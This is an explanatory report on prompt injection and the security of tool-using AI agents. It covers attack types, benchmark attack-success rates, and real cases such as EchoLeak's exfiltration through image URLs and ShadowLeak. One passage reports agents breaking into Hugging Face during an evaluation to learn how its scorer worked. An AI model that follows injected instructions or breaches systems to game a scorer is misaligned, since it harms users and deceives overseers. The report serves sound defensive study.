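# Adequacy of current safeguards for AI agents in high-stakes settings

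## How can an agent's inputs be manipulated, and what would adequate protection mean?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal set by a user or an organisation. Typical jobs include sorting correspondence, answering support tickets, installing software updates and handling purchases. Nearly all of them require the agent to read text written by outsiders, who can use it to try to steer the agent. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. A manipulated chatbot mostly produces bad text. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out that when the model has tools, the same manipulation leads to wrong actions, such as a payment, a deletion or a disclosed record.

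### The parts of an agent

The language model takes in text and produces more text, so it needs tools to send an email or move money. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as a mailbox search or a payment service, which developers describe to the model in a few sentences so that the model can request it. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or sessions. Conventional software called the runtime assembles the text that the model receives, keeps the passwords and access tokens, runs the requested tools and feeds back the results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts six components because it lists planning and the interface to other agents separately, but these four are enough to follow a task from start to finish.

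Suppose an office worker asks an agent to sort the morning's email by filing newsletters, answering meeting requests and forwarding invoices to accounts. The runtime builds a text from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant memory and the worker's request. The model uses that text to generate a structured request to list the unread messages. The runtime executes the request with the worker's own mail credentials and adds the result, perhaps forty messages from colleagues, suppliers and strangers, to the text. The model uses the longer text to generate the next request, which might be to open or move a message, or to draft or send a reply. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing report for the worker. Nobody reviews the steps in between unless the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) has made the agent stop for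 review.

The range of things an agent can reach in this way has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A growing share of these tools change something in the world rather than just look up information.

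### One stream of text

The developer's instructions, the worker's request and the strangers' emails reach the model as one continuous sequence. Markers show where one ends and the next begins, but according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), nothing in the architecture separates them, and a sentence in an email passes through the same computation as a sentence from the developer. Developers have also trained the model to follow instructions, since an agent that did not would be useless. As a result, it tends to follow instructions wherever they come from. Saying that a model "obeys" an instruction means only that its output is what the instruction asked for.

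Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Developers largely eliminated it with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such remedy can be applied inside a language model, because the model only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from all the text so far. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws a comparison with processors, which can be prevented from executing memory marked as data. It lists an equivalent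 separation inside a model's input, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

Neither work proves that separation is impossible, since both base their arguments on how present models operate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states more precisely that some risk of confusion remains as long as trusted instructions and untrusted content share the same context. Under that condition, marking content as untrusted but leaving it in the context can only reduce the risk. Designs that keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions might avoid this risk.

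Requiring the agent to ignore every instruction in an email would not help the office worker much either, because she asked it to answer meeting requests, which are instructions from strangers. The agent has to act on "please send me your free slots on Thursday" and ignore "please send me your contact list", although the two sentences look alike. A workable policy therefore needs a way to recognise instructions in the data and decide which ones the agent should follow.

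### The ways in

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes it as an attempt to write a prompt that moves the model from its original task to another. For example, a visitor succeeds at this by getting a museum's ticketing assistant to forget about tickets and answer in limericks.

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the agent by placing an instruction in something the agent will later retrieve, such as a web page, a document or an email. Google researchers who scanned the public web found that a good number of these instructions were pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) includes one, an instruction for visiting agents to "Tweet like a bird". David C gives a less innocent example, in which a job applicant's CV contains a hidden line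 instructing the recruiter's screening system to approve the application.

An agent is hijacked when an indirect injection succeeds. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the centre at the US standards institute NIST that tests AI systems, describes an agent that meets malicious instructions in its data and takes unintended, harmful actions. An agent that reads the bird line has received an injection, but it has been hijacked, harmlessly in this case, only if it starts to chirp. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses "hijacking" more narrowly, for cases in which the agent acts without leaking anything. The wider sense is more useful here because a leak is also something the attacker wanted.

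Tool poisoning manipulates an agent through a tool's description, its code or the output it returns. Descriptions matter because the model selects tools by reading them. The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. For example, if a weather tool's description calls it the best first step for any question, an agent might check the forecast before answering a request for a recipe.

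In memory poisoning, an attack in one session changes the agent's behavior in a later one. Suppose a recipe page says that the reader likes temperatures in kelvin, and the agent saves this as a user preference. Three weeks later, in an unrelated conversation, it reports the weather in kelvin. Chu explains that this is hard to catch because the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the effect looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

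Instructions can also travel from one agent to the next. If the mail agent copies the instruction to chirp like a bird into its summary, a calendar agent that reads the summary may start adding chirps to its invitations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to implicit trust in the output of earlier agents, because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. The calendar agent never read the attacker's page, so an inspection of its sources would show only the mail agent's summary.

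### Borrowed permissions

Whoever hijacks an agent can use its access. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program with wide permissions, and it is confused when someone who lacks those permissions gets the program to use them on their behalf. Works such as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) now apply the term to agents, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent version as an authorized agent being put to a use that was not intended.

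The simplest case involves no hidden text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everybody's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it runs the query. Ordinary access control can prevent this because the runtime can check the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

The same check fails against indirect injection. The office worker is allowed to send mail, search her files and forward invoices, so a check on her permissions passes even when a stranger's sentence causes the agent to do one of these things. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the runtime to check, at each tool call, how much authority the user delegated for this task and where the text that prompted the call came from. Conventional access control covers the first. Few earlier systems had reason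 to track the second, and tracking it is awkward for an inbox, which the agent needs permission to read but which also contains other people's instructions.

Attacks carried out through a trusted agent can be hard to detect. The five countries' agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Every entry in the audit log carries the agent's identity, so the entries appear legitimate and the organisation discovers the fraud late. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a related problem in scientific computing clusters, where a hijacked agent with valid credentials can send data out through its encrypted connection to the model provider. The usual tools for detecting intrusions and data loss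 have difficulty interpreting that traffic.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says designers should therefore assume that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. An attacker could already do considerable harm with the mailbox agent's tools, because the agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

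### What makes a setting high-stakes

Whether protection is adequate depends first on how severe the possible attacks are. CAISI's staff tested hijacks that ranged from making an agent send an innocuous email to making it copy a user's largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. They caution that the second kind should not be disregarded even if it rarely succeeds. An average success rate hides this difference in severity because it counts a stray email and a ransom demand equally.

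It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. A newsletter moved to the wrong folder is easy to move back, but a sent email can't be taken back, and often a payment or a dose of medicine can't be either. Speed makes this worse. The five countries' agencies note that agents can outpace human monitoring, so an error may have run through a chain of further steps before anyone reads the first log entry.

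The harm may also fall on people who never chose the agent. When a recruiter uses a language model to screen applications, honest applicants can lose interviews to candidates who hid text in their CVs, and they will probably never find out. Patients, account holders and customers of a power company are in the same position. They cannot weigh the agent's convenience against its risk because the convenience goes to someone else.

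The stakes depend more on what an agent can do than on the sector it works in. An agent that summarises a hospital's canteen menu is low-stakes, while one that can pay a small firm's invoices is not. Help Net Security reports that, according to researchers at the security company Forcepoint, a browser assistant that can only summarise is a poor target, while one that can send emails, run commands or process payments is a valuable one. The five countries' agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, though they note at the start of the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

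### Five tests of adequacy

There is no agreed standard for how much protection is enough. The agencies call the relevant standards immature, and say that gaps in present evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The terminology is also unsettled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft taxonomy of attacks for NIST by Hamin and four co-authors, invited comments on its terms until 18 December 2026. Without a standard, five questions can be used to assess a practice: whether it prevents hijacking, whether it limits the damage if a hijack succeeds, whether it reveals the attack, whether it allows the organisation to recover, and whether the evidence for these answers holds against attackers who adapt.

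Dongol counts a prompt injection as a leak only if it releases information that the agent's task would not have released anyway. In Dongol's example, an assistant's owner lets it send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email instead instructs the assistant to send the calendar, and it does, the injection has worked, but the attacker has learned nothing that a polite request would not have revealed. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and a similar email extracts it, that is a leak, because the task would never have released the code. This criterion is sensible for secrets, but it does not cover an agent that an attacker induces to delete files or pay a bill. Adequate protection must also let the agent do its task, as Dongol acknowledges, because a monitor that blocks every action would satisfy the criterion perfectly.

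The reset code illustrates the second test. If the assistant had never held the code, the same successful injection would have gained the attacker nothing of value. Detection, the third test, depends on how the attacker got in. A reviewer who reads one day's log may notice an odd outgoing email but will miss a false preference that entered memory three weeks earlier.

Recovery is the test that is most often impossible to pass in high-stakes settings. A deployer can restore deleted files from a backup, but when nobody can reverse an action, protection depends entirely on prevention and damage limitation.

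The fifth test concerns the other four. An organisation that tries a fixed list of known attacks learns only how its agent handles those attacks. CAISI's staff found that the success rate rose steeply once they developed attacks for the particular model they were testing, and real attackers have a strong incentive to do the same. Dongol observes that no benchmark can show that every attack will fail. A mathematical proof can give a guarantee of this kind, within limits. Dongol's proofs apply to agents that settle on a plan before they read any untrusted text. They don't cover agents whose model chooses every step, like the one sorting the office worker's mail.

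A good result against attacks through one input channel may also fail to hold for others. Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack that stays entirely within another. The proof nearly restates its assumption that the control inspects only its own layer, but many real controls do have this limitation. For example, a filter on incoming mail does not inspect the memory store.

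Whether a safeguard works, whether any rule requires it, and whether deployers use it are separate questions. A regulator can require human approval for payments without any evidence that the approvers catch manipulated ones. A well-tested limit on an agent's access protects nobody if the deployer switches it off to save time. SQL injection, a flaw that developers can properly fix, is a discouraging precedent. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, but David C recalls that few of the many websites that depended on SQL had dealt with the risk by the time attacks peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches before better defaults became normal.

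## How often do attacks succeed in tests?

The usual measure of an agent's resistance to attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent perform the attacker's action under stated test conditions. The rate can vary greatly with those conditions, as CAISI showed in January 2025 using AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. CAISI's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's measurements. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases.

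CAISI's staff then developed new attacks for this model with red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute. They practised on a random part of the workspace tasks and measured the results on the rest, so a good result could not come from fitting the attack to the practice tasks. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments without adjustment.

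Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither number describes a current agent. But both measurements used the same model, and a buyer who knew only the first number would have thought it fairly safe. Researchers call an attack adaptive when someone develops it against the particular model or defence being tested.

### One try or many

A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. CAISI measured this with five attack tasks, including the harmless email and the ransom demand mentioned earlier. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try at each task to 80% with 25 tries.

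If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because the attacker fails overall only when all k tries fail. With p = 0.57 and k = 25, the chance of failing every time is 0.43^25, which is less than one in a billion. Five tasks with equal, independent chances of 57% would therefore have produced a rate of almost exactly 100%. CAISI measured 80%, so the tasks must have differed, and its results for the individual tasks confirm that they did. An invented example shows how such averages can arise. If four tasks succeed 71% of the time and the fifth never does, the average for one try is 57%. After 25 tries the attacker has almost certainly managed the first four and still not the fifth, which makes 80%.

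The same shortfall appears in newer tests. Several developers use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model after three different numbers of attempts. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column below applies the formula to each single-try rate.

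| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Measured rate | Rate if chances were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

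Attackers succeed much more often when they can keep trying, though less often than the formula predicts. This is probably because they break the weak scenarios early and spend their remaining tries on the strong ones. The single-try rate therefore understates a deployer's risk wherever a stranger can send a second email. An agent whose job resembles one of the weak scenarios is also more likely to be compromised than any average in the table suggests.

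### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a much larger test, a three-week public competition that Gray Swan held with $40,000 in prizes. Several developers of the tested models helped design the scenarios, and some of their employees are co-authors, as are staff of CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools in settings such as shopping, health care and finance in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a screen in eight. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for ten of the models, to be fair to models without it.

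Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Most attacks had to pass two judges. The first was a program that checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. The second scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning that the reply gave the user no hint of the injection or the harmful action. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the first, and two used only the second.

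The organisers required concealment because users tend to read an agent's last message and little else. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent email. The hijacked assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline. The full record of tool calls would reveal the problem, but it is long, and Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect such records effectively.

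This requirement lowers the published rates, because a hijack usually did not count if the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, giving a published rate of 8.5%. Only about 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed, so its total hijacking rate, concealed or not, must have been near 2%. The higher figures are more relevant to an organisation worried about irreversible payments.

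In other respects the test favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, they knew the exact action they had to provoke, and they saw each response before trying again. A stranger who emails a company knows much less, and might first have to discover what tools the company's agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The test was also limited in that participants could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

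Even as an upper bound, the figures depend on the attackers' skill. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models, on a replica of the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human red teamers succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios against the same model. The competition's low rates may therefore partly reflect the limits of human patience and ingenuity.

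Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. The organisers reran 2,679 of them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of between 44% and 81% on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the least resistant models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks developed on the most resistant model may therefore work on many others, including models that nobody has targeted before.

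### Longer jobs at the command line

The competition's agents acted for a single turn. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on whole jobs, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, with limits of 20 to 60 steps. The researchers, at Vanderbilt University, combined 40 jobs with 56 attacks of their own. Eleven aimed to steal data, 13 to alter it, 12 to gain extra privileges, ten to damage the system or disable its protections, and ten to bring in untrustworthy software. They hid the attacks in places an agent normally reads, such as files, settings and the output of commands. They recorded 41,824 attacked runs with 19 models, and the rates below come from the 26,220 that had no added defence.

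Another language model judged that the injected instruction had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in 19.6% of runs on average. A program that looked for concrete traces, such as altered credentials, found them in 15.4%. The table shows 11 of the models, with the share of attacked runs in which the judge found that the agent still completed its user's task.

| Model | Hijacked, by judge | Hijacked, by traces | User's task completed under attack |
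|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
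| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the best result in the judge's column, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is no evidence of robustness, because the model often reached the spending limit before it finished. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs that human reviewers classed as hijacked, although the researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases in that sample. The program sometimes counted an ordinary action as a hijacking because it resembled the attacker's.

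Success rates varied widely by type of job, with attacks succeeding in 51.6% of runs on a technical writing job and 4.6% on an image processing job. Security jobs were not reliably safer, and attacks on one of them succeeded in 49.1% of runs. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as another requirement of the job and carried it out along with the requested work. Much as in the competition, a user who checks only whether the work is finished would have no reason to suspect an attack.

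Nguyen and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each model, so a determined attacker might do better. Their agents ran in a very simple runtime, in which the model issues one command at a time. When they repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and jobs, only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of that drop may be chance, since an attack that succeeds once can fail when repeated under the same conditions. Still, the runtime evidently matters, and the rates in the table do not apply to other products.

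### What the developers report

Developers publish newer figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from an earlier 96.23%. This means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The earlier figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also reports 3.77% for that model. Astra withstood 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly.

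OpenAI ran these tests itself, using automated attacks from GPT-Red, which it also uses to train its models to resist injection. Some of Astra's improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's attacks, and the success rate for a different attacker could be higher. Even a rate of 0.21% is a concern if an attacker can easily make many attempts, because about 330 independent attempts would give an even chance of success. In practice, the number needed is probably larger in most environments and much smaller in a few weak ones.

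Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what a browser agent will meet, but nobody can sample attacks that do not exist yet.

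On the Gray Swan benchmark, where an attacker had 15 tries, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor. Schneier also lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 2.6% and Sonnet 5 at 5.9%. Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%, was the most resistant model from another developer, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%. These figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, so the developer of the model with the lowest rate published the comparison, although the test was Gray Swan's.

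The safeguards around a model also affect how often attacks succeed, but their effect varied with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a separate test of browser agents, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic allowed its attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but the percentages are shares of all attacks. A rate of 1.4% could mean that attacks occasionally succeed in every environment or that they often succeed in a few, which would be much worse for anyone deploying an agent in one of those few.

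### A review without attacks

An 11% figure that circulated in June 2026 is not comparable with the others because it did not come from testing attacks on agents. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covered the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claimed in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive" a single hostile document, but the reviewers had not shown the agents one. They worked from public evidence, which Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* lists as vendors' documents, published vulnerabilities and independent research. Help Net Security called the reviewers independent researchers, but Adversa AI, an AI security company, leads the project, with contributors from several other organisations.

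Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that each agent is scored from 1 to 10 for its exposure to attack, from 1 to 10 for the damage it could do, and from 0 to 15 for its defences. The 11% are the agents that scored at least 5 for exposure and at least 7 for defences. An agent with equally strong defences but an exposure score below 5 falls into a different category, so it counts among the 89% that supposedly failed. The reviewers scored only default settings, so optional safeguards earned no points, and a safeguard that only the vendor had described could earn at most two of three points.

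The overall score is B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5). When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B, so an agent capable of more damage scores higher. This is defensible because the score should express how much capability an organisation can safely use, but it would make no sense as a measure of how easily someone could hijack the agent. Adversa AI describes an agent's placement as "a starting point for a risk conversation, not a verdict". The review provides useful evidence about the defaults that vendors document, but it contains no attack success rates.

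### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Astra's 0.21%, Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-5's 26.3% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted single queries, Gray Swan allowed 15 tries, and Nguyen and colleagues counted whole jobs with one prepared attack in each. Even within one dataset, the success rate depends on the denominator. In the public competition, participants could try an attack privately before they submitted it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count (35%), because each scenario received many attempts.

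The tests also differed in their attackers and in how they defined success. A prepared list of attacks, a paid volunteer and a model trained to attack are not equally dangerous, as the CAISI and GPT-Red results both show. Most of the competition counted an attack as successful only if it was concealed, while concealment didn't matter in INFUSE.

Two sets of tests ranked the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic. In the Gray Swan comparison, the rates were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A deployer looking for the version with the lowest rate would pick Luna based on OpenAI's tests and Sol based on Gray Swan's, and neither set of figures covers the deployer's own tools and data. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages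 are not the probability of a breach in real use.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable but still imperfect, because the competition's participants spread their efforts unevenly and Nguyen and colleagues did not use the same number of runs for every model.

### Do more capable models resist better?

Comparisons within families of models give the idea some support. In the competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's largest model, 1.0% against the middle one and 1.3% against the smallest. Newer models also often did better than their predecessors, as with Opus 5 and Astra. Of the competition's reused attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reused set included attacks that had already beaten the older model, which made its result look worse.

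Across model families, capability is only weakly related to how often attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of −0.28 with another test of knowledge. In their results, GPT-5 was hijacked three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The smallest Qwen model resisted attacks best within its family, though it was also the newest.

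Training seems to explain a model's resistance to attacks better than general ability does. Dziemian and colleagues infer this from the large differences between developers, and OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to training against GPT-Red. If that is right, a deployer can't assume that a more capable model will be safer unless its developer has also worked on resistance to attacks.

A successful attack may do more harm when the model is more capable. In INFUSE, the judge found Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, hijacked in 29.9% of runs, but only 16.2% of runs showed concrete traces of the attack. The model often seems to have adopted the attacker's goal but failed to achieve it, just as it usually failed at its user's task. The judge found GPT-5 hijacked in 26.3% of runs, and 25.8% showed concrete traces.

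## What has happened to agents in real use?

Tests show that attackers can hijack agents, but not how often anyone does so with malicious intent. The public record is hard to interpret because writers use "incident" for both demonstrations and exploitations. In a demonstration, which describes nearly all the famous cases, security researchers attack a real product, tell the vendor and publish their account, usually after the vendor has fixed the problem. In an exploitation, someone attacks other people's agents to steal, defraud or destroy.

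METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, apparently to learn how its scorer worked. Nobody had planted instructions telling them to do this, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped them.

### EchoLeak

The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a worker's questions using the worker's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal some of this material by sending the worker a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

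The email sat in the mailbox until the worker asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The worker did not have to open it or click on anything. The injected instructions made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the program displaying the answer tried to load the image, it sent the address, including those details, towards the attacker's server. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a deployer who checked only its list of tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

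Microsoft had safeguards against several parts of this attack. A filter looked for prompt injections, but the email passed because it read like an ordinary business request. A second safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A third allowed the display to load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The link remover and the list of approved sites were ordinary software outside the model, so text in an email could not alter them, but they still failed because their rules had gaps.

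Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

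Microsoft said it knew of no customers attacked through EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle. It did work on a real product, but no victim is known. Customers could hardly have reported an attack, because they would have seen at most a broken image, and the email told Copilot not to mention where its instructions came from. Microsoft may have been better able to detect one, since the stolen data would have passed through its service.

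### Other demonstrations on real products

ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can read a connected Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of a campaign against real users.

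A harmless-looking input can become dangerous when an agent has access to both public and private data. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published a demonstration of this on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects and lets anyone file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public one. Agents can work with the site through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol. Using projects that Invariant Labs had set up for the purpose, the demonstration showed a malicious issue hijacking an agent through this server and making it send out data from private projects. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* summarises the case from a Cisco report.

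The agent could read the stranger's issue and the private projects with the same credentials. Checking the owner's permissions would not have helped, because the owner was entitled to read both. There was no rule against carrying private data into a public place. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix this alone, because the server was working as designed. A deployer can reduce the risk by giving the agent access to one project at a time.

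TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a Salt Labs test in which Manus, a general-purpose agent, warned its owner too late. The researchers connected Manus to Gmail and sent it an email with a hidden instruction. Manus identified this first attempt as malicious and told the owner. The researchers then disguised the content, and Manus decoded it and ran the resulting code on a server before warning anyone. The code was harmless, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw. If the same access had allowed a payment, the warning would have come after the money was gone.

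Such demonstrations are now frequent. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and an agent's stored memory. These demonstrations show that products on the market had exploitable flaws, but they give little indication of how many criminals had found the same flaws first.

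### What attackers have done

The clearest thefts have come through tools. Help Net Security describes a fake package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that imitated an email integration for agents and secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. This was tool poisoning through code. The agent only had to send an ordinary email, and the model did not have to follow any malicious instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. The deployer needed to check who had written the tool.

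Poisoned tools also exist in large numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 public "skills", which are small add-ons for agents, and found thousands that were malicious and tens of thousands that were suspicious. In a campaign known as FakeGit, criminals created about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub projects to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as servers for the Model Context Protocol, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Much of this is conventional malware presented as agent tools, and it may deceive the person who installs it rather than the agent.

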